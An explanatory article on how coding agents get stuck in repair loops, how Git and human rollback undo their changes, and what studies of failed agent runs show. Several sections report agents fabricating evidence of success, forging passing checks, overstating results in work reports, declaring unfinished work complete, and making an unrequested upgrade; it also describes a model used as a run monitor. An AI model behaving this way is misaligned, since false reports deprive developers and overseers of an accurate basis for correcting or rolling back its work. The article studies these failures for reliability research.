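# Reverting changes made by coding agents: repair loops, version control and human rollback

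## How coding agents change a project and how changes are undone

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. It reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it submits its work or something stops it. When an edit is wrong, the agent usually tries to repair it with another edit. When the repairs stop helping, the common remedy is to roll back, or return the project to an earlier state. Programmers had tools for this long before language models existed, and they, rather than the agent, often decide to roll back.

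Suppose a small company's billing program shows 4 March as 3 April on its invoices. The invoice data puts the day first, but a shared function reads dates with the month first. The user asks an agent to fix this, and the agent switches the order in the shared function. The invoices are now correct, but the payroll export uses the same function and its dates put the month first, so payroll breaks. When the user complains, the agent finds the payroll dates swapped and switches the order back, which fixes payroll but makes the invoices wrong again.

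After two more rounds, the code has half a dozen special cases spread over four files, and the user gives up and restores yesterday's version. This brings back the original invoice bug, but the user understands the project again. A better fix would have been to make each part of the program specify which order its dates use, but the agent missed it because each repair dealt only with the latest complaint. This is a repair loop, in which an agent keeps trying to fix a problem without getting closer to a solution.

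### The agent's cycle

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program. An ordinary program around the model, the scaffold (or harness), does that work: it supplies the model's tools, runs its commands and decides when a run ends. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found the same plain cycle as the main structure of seven, among them OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. For the date bug it would go roughly like this:

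1. The scaffold sends the model its context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. At the start that means the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes a little reasoning and names an action, such as searching the project for the function that reads dates.
3. The scaffold runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the context and sends the whole text to the model again.
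5. The model picks another action: open the file, change a line, run the tests. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run exhausts its budget of steps or money.

The full record of a run, with every step and everything that came back, is its trajectory.

Within a run, a model can draw on its third repair attempt only while the text describing that attempt is still in its context. Fan and colleagues, whose measurements Rombaut cites, found that when a scaffold keeps the whole conversation, the input to each call grows linearly with the number of calls. If every step adds 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the fiftieth call takes in 100,000 tokens, and all fifty calls together take in about 2.5 million. Models have a maximum input length, so many scaffolds eventually shorten the history. Rombaut counted seven ways of doing this, from cutting off old text to having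 a model summarise it. Either can remove the details of an early failed attempt, which is one of several reasons agents repeat themselves.

Other designs give the user or the scaffold more control. In Aider, the user chooses the files and starts each round of edits. After an edit, Aider automatically runs the tests and a linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it. If either fails, Aider sends the error output back to the model, up to a set number of attempts. Agentless, by contrast, has no feedback between its stages. By default, it generates 20 candidate fixes independently and picks one by majority vote. Because no attempt builds on an earlier one, Agentless can't fall into the billing program's loop, but it also can't use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

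Most research on how agents fail relies on trajectories, the records of an agent's steps during a run. According to Rombaut, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones. Bouzenia and Pradel found that in failed runs, agents repeated cycles of actions without adapting to the results. Rombaut fairly criticizes these studies for running different scaffolds with different models (in one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one scaffold and DeepSeek-V3 in another). As a result, readers can't tell whether the scaffold or the model caused the difference. Those models are also well behind the current ones.

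### What tests show and what they leave out

Tests usually provide an agent's best evidence about its own edits. A test is a short program that runs part of the project on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. When a test fails, the scaffold can give the model the test's name, the expected and actual values, and often the line where the error occurred. These details are more precise than most bug reports from people.

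A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result on the inputs in that test. If the billing project has tests for invoices but none for payroll, every test passes after the agent's first edit, and the agent submits with nothing in its context to suggest that payroll has changed. If payroll does have a test, the agent sees a failure. But the failure doesn't show whether the fault is in the shared function, the payroll code or the test itself, and the agent can always make the test pass by editing it.

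It is unclear how much agents gain from writing their own tests. Rombaut reports that Ceka and colleagues found that writing tests early in a run correlates strongly with success. But when Chen and colleagues changed the instructions in a very simple scaffold so that agents wrote more or fewer tests, the success rate changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. The experiment should count for more than the correlation, because an agent that writes a good test early may already have understood the bug. Rombaut suggests that the benefit may come from a scaffold that forces the tests to run and acts on the results, but this is still a guess because his study compared source code and did not measure success rates.

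Tests also miss most of what makes code easy or hard to work on later. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, good code has to work and also has to let another engineer understand it and build on it. The half-dozen special cases in the billing program might pass every test and still make the code very hard to understand or extend. Tests let many bugs through, too. The bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service had all passed the checks the company had at the time. Anthropic later estimated that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change, it would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users and missed the rest.

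### Git and the ways of undoing a change

Most software projects record their past with a program called Git. Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, gives short definitions of the main ideas, and a reader needs only a few of them:

- The working files are the ordinary files on disk that the agent edits, inside a folder (the repository) whose changes Git can track.
- A commit is a saved bundle of changes with a time, an author and a message.
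- The history is the chain of commits that led to the present version.
- A branch is a separate line of commits, where a person or an agent can try something without disturbing the main version.
- An untracked file sits in the folder, but nobody has told Git to record it, so Git holds no earlier copy.
- A pull request is a proposed set of changes, usually on a branch, that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

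"Undoing" a change in Git can mean several different operations. Discarding uncommitted edits restores the working files to their last committed version, and the discarded edits normally cannot be recovered. `git reset` can move a branch back to an earlier commit, which removes the later commits from that branch's history. An option determines whether the working files go back too. `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses an old one and leaves the existing history unchanged.

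The billing user's choice among these depends on what the agent did. If the user committed last night and the agent has committed nothing since, discarding the edits is enough. If the agent committed each repair on its own branch, the user can move the branch back. If a colleague has already merged the repairs and other people have built on them, a cancelling commit is better because it doesn't rewrite history that others have copied. A helper file that the agent created and left untracked would normally remain after any of these, and the user would have to delete it separately.

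Coding agents can often find lost code using Git's reflog, a log of where its branches have pointed. Willison, who finds agents fluent in both basic and advanced Git, says that "everything in git can always be undone", so there is little risk in trying things. That is too strong if taken literally because, as Willison himself notes, someone must first have committed the code or saved it with Git's stash command. Git can't recover edits that were never committed or stashed, which is one reason several products now make their own checkpoints.

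Git's `bisect` command can also help determine how far back to go. Given a test for a bug and a range of commits, it searches by repeated halving for the commit that introduced the bug. Searching a thousand commits takes about ten tests. Willison points out that few developers bothered to learn the command and that agents can now handle the fiddly parts. However, if the agent saved a whole afternoon's edits as one commit, bisect can identify only that commit, not the edit that caused the bug. The method is also designed for projects that went from good to bad only once. In a repair loop like the one in the billing program, the invoice bug disappears and returns several times, so the search may find the second or third return and miss the first.

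### How much code agents write

Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. This probably understates the share slightly, because the tracing has gaps and automatic generators, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that the share had passed 90% by September, citing the company's amended stock-market filing.

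Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). But AI companies are not typical employers of programmers. The same article cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

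The volume of code makes it harder to catch bad changes by reading them. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines, and the company says that human review has become a new bottleneck.

### What "human rollback is necessary" can mean

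Someone who says that human rollback is necessary may mean that agents don't notice when they are stuck, that they can't restore a good state, or that they shouldn't have the authority to decide. Readers can easily confuse evidence for one of these claims with evidence for another.

In the billing example, the user noticed the loop and the agent didn't, although the agent's context contained all the evidence it needed, including several reversals of the same line. Anthropic says people are still better, for now, at knowing "when an approach is a dead end". Another result in the same document partly contradicts this. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher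 had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Noticing someone else's mistake is also a different skill from noticing one's own after forty steps of defending it. Neither the agent nor a person has to do the noticing, since a scaffold can count repeated actions and stop the run.

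Restoring a good state is often easy. If the right commit exists, one command restores it, and some scaffolds routinely return to earlier states without asking anyone. DARS-Agent, one of the 13 that Rombaut examined, tries several alternatives at certain points in a run. To return to one of these points, it resets its isolated working environment to a clean state and replays every action from the beginning, which takes more work late in a run. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory and writes nothing to disk while it explores, so it can abandon a line of work without having to restore any files. Rombaut classes both as systems built mainly for automated benchmark tasks, where nobody else is editing the same files. In an office, the harder problem is more likely to be knowing which earlier state was good and whether the saved files include everything the agent changed.

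Even if agents became excellent at noticing mistakes and restoring earlier versions, teams would still have to settle who has the authority to order a rollback. Yesterday's version of the billing program may lack a colleague's work from this morning, and going back to it means accepting wrong invoices to avoid wrong payroll. The company has to live with that choice, and benchmark scores can't determine who should make it. Anthropic seems to treat authority as separate from skill. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one measure for how much AI research AI itself performs and another for how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. People can keep their authority without approving every rollback. A team could let an agent reset its own branch freely but require a person's consent before anything on the shared main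 branch changes.

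## How a failing run unfolds, from the first error to useless repair

The tests at the end of a run show that an agent failed, but not where it went wrong or what it did afterwards. To find out, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs step by step in *Failure as a Process*. For each run, they marked the error that caused the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

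The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment (a container) and tests. The tests check only the environment's final state, so the agent's intermediate steps don't affect its score.

Zhao and colleagues used three closed models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B), all from 2025. Each model ran in three scaffolds: the very light MiniSWE, the larger OpenHands with its many tools, and Terminus2, which gives the model a live terminal session. Each of the 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of its tasks.

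Agents have improved a great deal since then. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single attempt, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and The Decoder reports OpenAI's figure of 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2.1. The task set keeps changing (Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses version 4.1), so these scores aren't exactly comparable with the older ones. Still, the failure rates from 2025 are clearly out of date, and the ways agents fail may have changed too.

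To compare the systems fairly, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations covered. That left 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. They took about 71% of the runs from an earlier public collection and produced the rest themselves. They also dropped runs that timed out or broke off, mostly because of infrastructure faults. This omission is a drawback for studying repair loops, since an agent that keeps repeating failed repairs may well run out of time.

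Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, with evidence. Two people then independently read the whole trajectory, checked the evidence and settled every label, discussing the cases where they differed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.83 for the causes of errors and at least 0.94 for the time points. Both worked from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

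### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- The **decisive error** is the mistake that, seen afterwards, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the agent's first mistake.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which they observed no correct recovery.
- The **first visible sign** is the first output that shows something is wrong, such as an error message or a failed check. Some runs never produce one.

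The runs had a median length of 27 steps, and half had made their decisive error by step 7. The median lock-in came around step 12 and the median visible sign of the error around step 16, so the evidence typically appeared about ten steps after the error.

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was a single step, so there was even less time for repair than the medians of 7 and 12 suggest. The median gap can differ from the difference between the two medians. Suppose three runs make their decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 11 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 12. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are 9, 1 and 1 steps, so the median gap is 1.

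The gap was zero in 39% of the failed runs, three steps or more in 44%, and more than ten steps in 239 runs, a fifth of the total. Someone checking the agent every ten steps would have missed the window in most cases.

One of the runs shows how an error can stay hidden. GPT-5, running in Terminus2, had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. At step 2 it ran a line of commands that searched for the repository's hidden `.git` folder and then used `cd` to move into the folder containing it. Nothing came back. Since `cd` normally prints nothing when it works, the agent took the silence for success, but it was still in `/app`, outside the repository. (The search had probably found nothing. In that case the line, as GPT-5 wrote it, tells `cd` to move to the current folder, which it can do without complaint.)

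At step 6 the agent tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and continued. Zhao and colleagues identify this step as the point of lock-in. Over the next 16 steps the agent wrote every page of the site into the wrong folder without producing an error. An error appeared only at step 23, when the agent ran `git add -A` to record its work and Git reported that this was not a Git repository. The command `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

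Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs, most of them from Terminal-Bench and some from the same public collection. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. For example, an agent in the wrong folder can write good pages but keep putting them in the wrong place. On terminal tasks, 58.1% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 5.3% of those that followed a correct one.

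### Why the decisive errors happen

Zhao and colleagues concluded that in 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. They call these errors epistemic. In 32.8%, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, and in 9.4%, something in the environment blocked it or no category fitted. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, though their share ranged from 44% to 80%.

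More than half of the epistemic errors were false premises, in which the agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked. They caused 30.7% of all failures, more than any other type. Neglecting a stated requirement caused another 14.9%. Misreading output, disregarding warnings and acting before a basic check made up the rest.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate a false premise with a run by Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE. The task was to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` with particular access rules. The agent began with `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights, and the terminal returned `sudo: not found`. The error means that `sudo` isn't installed, which is common in containers, where the agent is often already the administrator. Gemini took it to mean that it had no administrator rights.

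Gemini's next command tried to create the folder without `sudo` and, if that worked, to create a user group with `sudo`. The only error was again `sudo: not found`. The second step would run only if the first succeeded, so the folder almost certainly existed by then. Gemini nevertheless said it lacked permission to create the folder and tried a temporary folder instead, where it misread the same error in the same way. It finally built everything in its home directory, with the right group and access rules. A final check confirmed the rules and listed the folder's owner as `root`, the administrator account. Gemini had therefore had the rights it thought it lacked all along, and the folder it built was useless for the task because it was in the wrong place.

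The labellers could fairly have classed this case as missing knowledge instead, since an agent that firmly understood what "not found" means would not have drawn that conclusion. The split between 58% and 33% therefore depends a good deal on where they set the boundary between categories. However the case is labelled, the agent could have settled the matter in one step by checking which account the terminal was using.

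Agents in other systems also overlook evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. This is only supporting evidence, because a Claude model did the labelling and most of the tasks were research questions, not programming.

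### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the others, the agent kept going. Zhao and colleagues sorted all the runs by what the agent spent most of the remaining steps doing, and they count every step after lock-in as wasted.

| What the agent mostly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
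| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of the runs, but these runs accounted for 39% of the wasted steps because the agents kept going for so long. An agent in this state has noticed that something is wrong and has a theory of the fault, so it has a reason to continue and something to try next. Each repair is plausible if the theory is right, and when one fails, the agent tends to look for a better repair instead of questioning the theory. In the billing program that reads dates in the wrong order, an agent that thinks the trouble lies in the special cases always sees a reason to try adding another.

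Runs in which the agent kept repeating the same approach made up 15% of the failed runs but 29% of the wasted steps, nearly twice their share. For repairs to the wrong problem, the ratio was about 1.6. The repetitive runs had a lower median, so a minority of very long ones must account for much of their waste. Together, these two behaviours, the closest in the table to a repair loop, accounted for 39% of the failed runs and 68% of the wasted steps.

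Current models seem to fail differently. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 69 long programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, with a limit of two to four hours per request, and the agent always continues from its own earlier code. Only 12% of the failed requests ran to within five minutes of the time limit. Judging by a large sample of final reports, agents declared 52% of the failed requests complete without naming any gap. In another 26%, they named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

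These agents more often stop too early than too late, which is nearly the opposite of the 2025 pattern. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were partial exceptions, running out of time in 39% and 24% of their failures. Zeng and colleagues measured time but not the content of each step, so a session that ended after forty minutes could still have included a loop. The tasks are also quite different from those in Terminal-Bench. Even so, the long tails of useless repair are probably the most dated part of the table.

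The newer agents still dismissed evidence of errors. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the result because the inherited code behaved the same way, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a type checker that flagged 11 methods, then judged those methods acceptable.

### How successful runs recover

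Agents make mistakes in successful runs as well as failed ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs and made no observable mistake in the other 29%.

Agents still recovered in only about 27% of the runs in which they made an error. The 71% comes to about 433 runs, and all 1,184 failed runs also contained an error. Rahman and colleagues found a similar rate, 30.5%, but the studies' data overlap, so this check is less independent than it appears.

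Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, against 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should cap its repair effort once it has gone past the typical successful length. A strict cap at the median would be a mistake, since about half of the successful recoveries took at least that long. Harder tasks also need longer repairs and fail more often, whatever the agent does. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. A long repair is a reason to re-examine the diagnosis, but weak grounds for stopping the run.

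Successful and failed runs differed most in how agents treated error messages and other warnings. These appeared about equally often in both (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and in only 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Part of this gap may come from the counting method, since a successful run has no lock-in and the agent has the whole run to respond, while in a typical failed run it had about a dozen steps. Even so, the gap is wide, and it fits the `sudo` case, where the agent received the same message several times and never reconsidered what it meant.

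Recovery also depends on whether the environment gives useful warnings. In the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent's own reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet agents still solved 72% of those tasks because failing tests and error reports revealed the mistakes. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. If it holds, Terminal-Bench results probably understate how well agents recover in projects with good tests.

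Two attempts at the same task in *Multi-step SWE* show how comparing a change with the original program can catch a mistake. In one, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests, and the attempt failed. In the other, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reverted the upgrade. Zeng and colleagues found that agents in passing runs tended to test against something independent, such as the original program or an official test suite. In failing runs, agents often relied on tests they had written themselves. If an agent misreads a requirement, its own test will contain the same mistake.

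### Fabricated success

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point used fake evidence to claim results or completion. The table shows 15% because it counts only runs in which fabrication filled most of the remaining steps. Rahman and colleagues also found fabrication in their runs, where agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check.

According to Zhao and colleagues, 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in, the point after which nobody observed a correct recovery. The median starting point was the lock-in step itself. They conclude that agents fabricate in response to a failure they can't repair, rather than causing it by fabricating. The timing supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because an agent that starts faking results has usually stopped looking for real ones, and labellers would naturally place lock-in at that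 moment.

A report can be false even when the evidence in it is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents against records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing checks.

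In one of these sessions, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist in time. After a restart, the same errors came back because the agent's code had discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit but never checked that it worked. Such a report misleads the person deciding whether to roll back much as a fabricated one would, because it gives them no reason to look further. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a claim.

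Current agents' reports on their own work are unreliable. When an agent in *Multi-step SWE* declared a request complete and named no shortcoming, its work still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, only slightly less than the 65% for all requests. The failure rate after such reports ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7.

### Catching a failure while the run is still going

All three time points are identified in hindsight. To test whether a failure can be recognised earlier, Zhao and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. They cut off 300 failed and 300 successful runs at several points and gave the monitor only the part before each cut. It had to classify each of the 2,659 excerpts by whether the run had already passed lock-in. Unlike a detector that counts repeated commands, it had to interpret what the agent was doing.

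The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most locked-in excerpts. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The median warning time before lock-in was zero steps. Depending on the setting, the monitor flagged 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The requirements helped most with errors that are hidden without them. If an agent forgets that a file must be in a certain format, its behaviour can look sensible to an observer who doesn't know about the format. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. Environment problems tend to produce obvious errors, and the requirements made little difference to recall for those (38% against 42%). A scaffold normally has the full text of the task, so the higher figures are more realistic for practical use.

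The monitor raised false alarms on only 2 to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs. But half of the runs in this experiment failed, and with an agent that rarely fails, the monitor's precision would be lower because a larger share of its alarms would be false. A newer monitor might well do better. This one mostly confirmed that a run was already lost, which could avoid wasted steps but would seldom leave time to prevent the failure.

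### Whether an "unrecoverable" run was really lost

Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable after lock-in, meaning only that they did not see the agent recover. They state that this does not show recovery was impossible. In the run with the misplaced website, lock-in came at step 6, but when Git finally reported the problem at step 23, the agent had a finished site in the wrong folder. It could have found or created the repository and moved the pages there with a few commands.

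Researchers can test whether a run was already lost at a given step by restarting the agent from that step many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, using Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. For 47 failed runs, they rebuilt the exact state of the environment at various steps, gave the agent its earlier conversation, and let it continue with a fresh random seed and the remaining budget. They ran an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

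The share of continuations from a given step that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is V(t−1) − V(t). A failed run ends at zero, so its losses, minus any partial recoveries, add up to the chance it started with. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. A failed run might drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in one bad step, or lose 0.05 in each of ten steps.

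Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one where the agent's chance of success falls the most. It came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, which agrees well with the finding from Terminal-Bench. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, though nothing about the search looked like an error. The number of successful continuations fell from 9 out of 32 before the search to none out of 32 after it.

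Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step from which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the decisive step, whereas Zhao and colleagues observed a window of one step. The two figures come from different models and tasks, and the SWE-bench runs were about twice as long, so they are not directly comparable. But one would expect a difference in this direction, because a single failed run shows only one way the agent might have continued.

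The repeated continuations also suggest that not every failure has a decisive error. In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chances of success. In the other 30, those chances declined gradually over many steps. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of the failures they studied. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run, but in many of those runs it may be only the most noticeable of several bad decisions.

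Reading a trajectory afterwards is an unreliable way to find the step that caused the failure. Shen and colleagues asked four strong models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method used to locate the decisive step found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. It is more telling that the agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps the researchers tested. A human software engineer did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps tested.

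In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent had already settled on a wrong explanation while reading the code, before it had changed any of the project's files. This makes it hard to decide how far to roll back, and it limits what restoring the files can achieve.

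## Why further attempts stop helping

If an agent settles on a wrong explanation of the problem before its first edit, every later repair starts from the same mistake. Clearing the agent's context may help it drop that explanation. But agents also get stuck for other reasons, which need different remedies. If the user has asked for two incompatible things, for example, clearing the context can't help.

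### Three forms of loop

In the simplest loop, the agent repeats the same action. For example, it runs a failing test, reads the error, and runs the test again without changing anything. *Wink* (2026), a study of a coding agent built into a programming editor, treats three or more similar tool calls in a row as a warning sign.

Two fixes can also undo each other, as the invoice and payroll repairs did in the billing program. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made models keep revising short programs, even those that needed no changes. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%.

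The hardest loop to recognise consists of varied repairs built on one wrong diagnosis, because each new repair can look like progress. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the algebra library SymPy, which gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. SWE-agent treated the wrong kind of division as the likely cause, added a check and solved the task. Two other agents, Prometheus and OpenHands, attributed the error to the way a function called `apart` handled symbols. Prometheus's change caused recursion errors, so it added logic to handle those and never re-examined its diagnosis. OpenHands patched a series of increasingly unrelated errors until its own tests gave the expected output, but its patch failed the project's test for division.

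### What repetition and length show

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three agents. They marked a repetition wherever an agent took the same action twice in a row without any new effect. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of consecutive pairs of actions were repetitions, against 5.3% in its successful ones. The figures were 7.3% and 0% for AutoCodeRover, and 1.3% and 0.5% for OpenHands. The sample had only about ten successful runs per agent, so AutoCodeRover's 0% is weak evidence. Even in failed runs, agents seldom repeated themselves exactly, so most of the wasted work must have taken other forms.

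RepairAgent, which used the old GPT-3.5 model, often wrote some version of "The previous fix failed, I need to suggest a new one" without analyzing why it had failed. On one bug it had a correct patch by the sixth step, but submitted an empty fix while trying to refine that patch. It concluded that its earlier fixes hadn't worked, and the run continued to step 38.

Failed runs also tend to be longer. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful runs 22. But RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or is stopped, and it has a limit of 40 steps, so this mostly shows that failed runs used all their steps. AutoCodeRover, which stops after applying a patch, had similar average lengths for failed and successful runs. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were longer in all six of their comparisons. The largest relative gap was for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified,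 where failed runs averaged 99 steps and successful runs 54.

These findings are only correlations, as Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge about their own. A hard task can cause both a long run and a failure. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested this explanation with 19 agents that had all attempted the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This may be because stronger agents work longer. Holding both the agent and the task fixed would have required repeated runs, and they had only one run per agent on each task.

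*DUPLEX* (2026) found repeated local behaviour, such as editing the same file several times and rerunning similar tests, in 211 of 223 unresolved runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Agents also do this when a repair is going well, so the repetition alone doesn't show that failed attempts do harm. To test that, researchers have to change the history of attempts and keep the task the same.

### Past errors in the context

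*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy, using a task that needs almost no reasoning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

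A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, so longer tasks would fail more often even if the accuracy of each step stayed constant. But Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual steps fell too, and it fell further as they put more errors into the history. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, got worse after a faulty one. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more.

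Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. With thinking switched on, however, Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to complete tasks rather than to continue the text. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Modern coding agents mostly use reasoning models, so the effect of past errors probably matters less than it did for the models of early 2025.

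Earlier wrong answers may still harm later attempts. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models attempted the same spatial puzzles many times, with and without earlier wrong answers in the context. If the wrong answers did no harm, a model should usually solve the same puzzles with them as without them. The correlation between a model's results in the two conditions was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Earlier wrong answers can evidently make a model fail problems it normally solves, though these correlations don't measure how much its accuracy drops.

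Past errors can also help agents recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within agents' runs and found that agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when the earlier one was of the same type, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may just be easier to fix.

An experiment with newer models gives a better reason not to delete errors from the record. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a planning task in which an agent fills the squares of a grid, for instance with a week's meals. They froze 319 runs after the agent entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few unfinished squares ended up correct.

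When the researchers added a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the new model got 66% of these squares right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. They also tried rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The new model then got 44% right, compared with 50% when they left the history unchanged.

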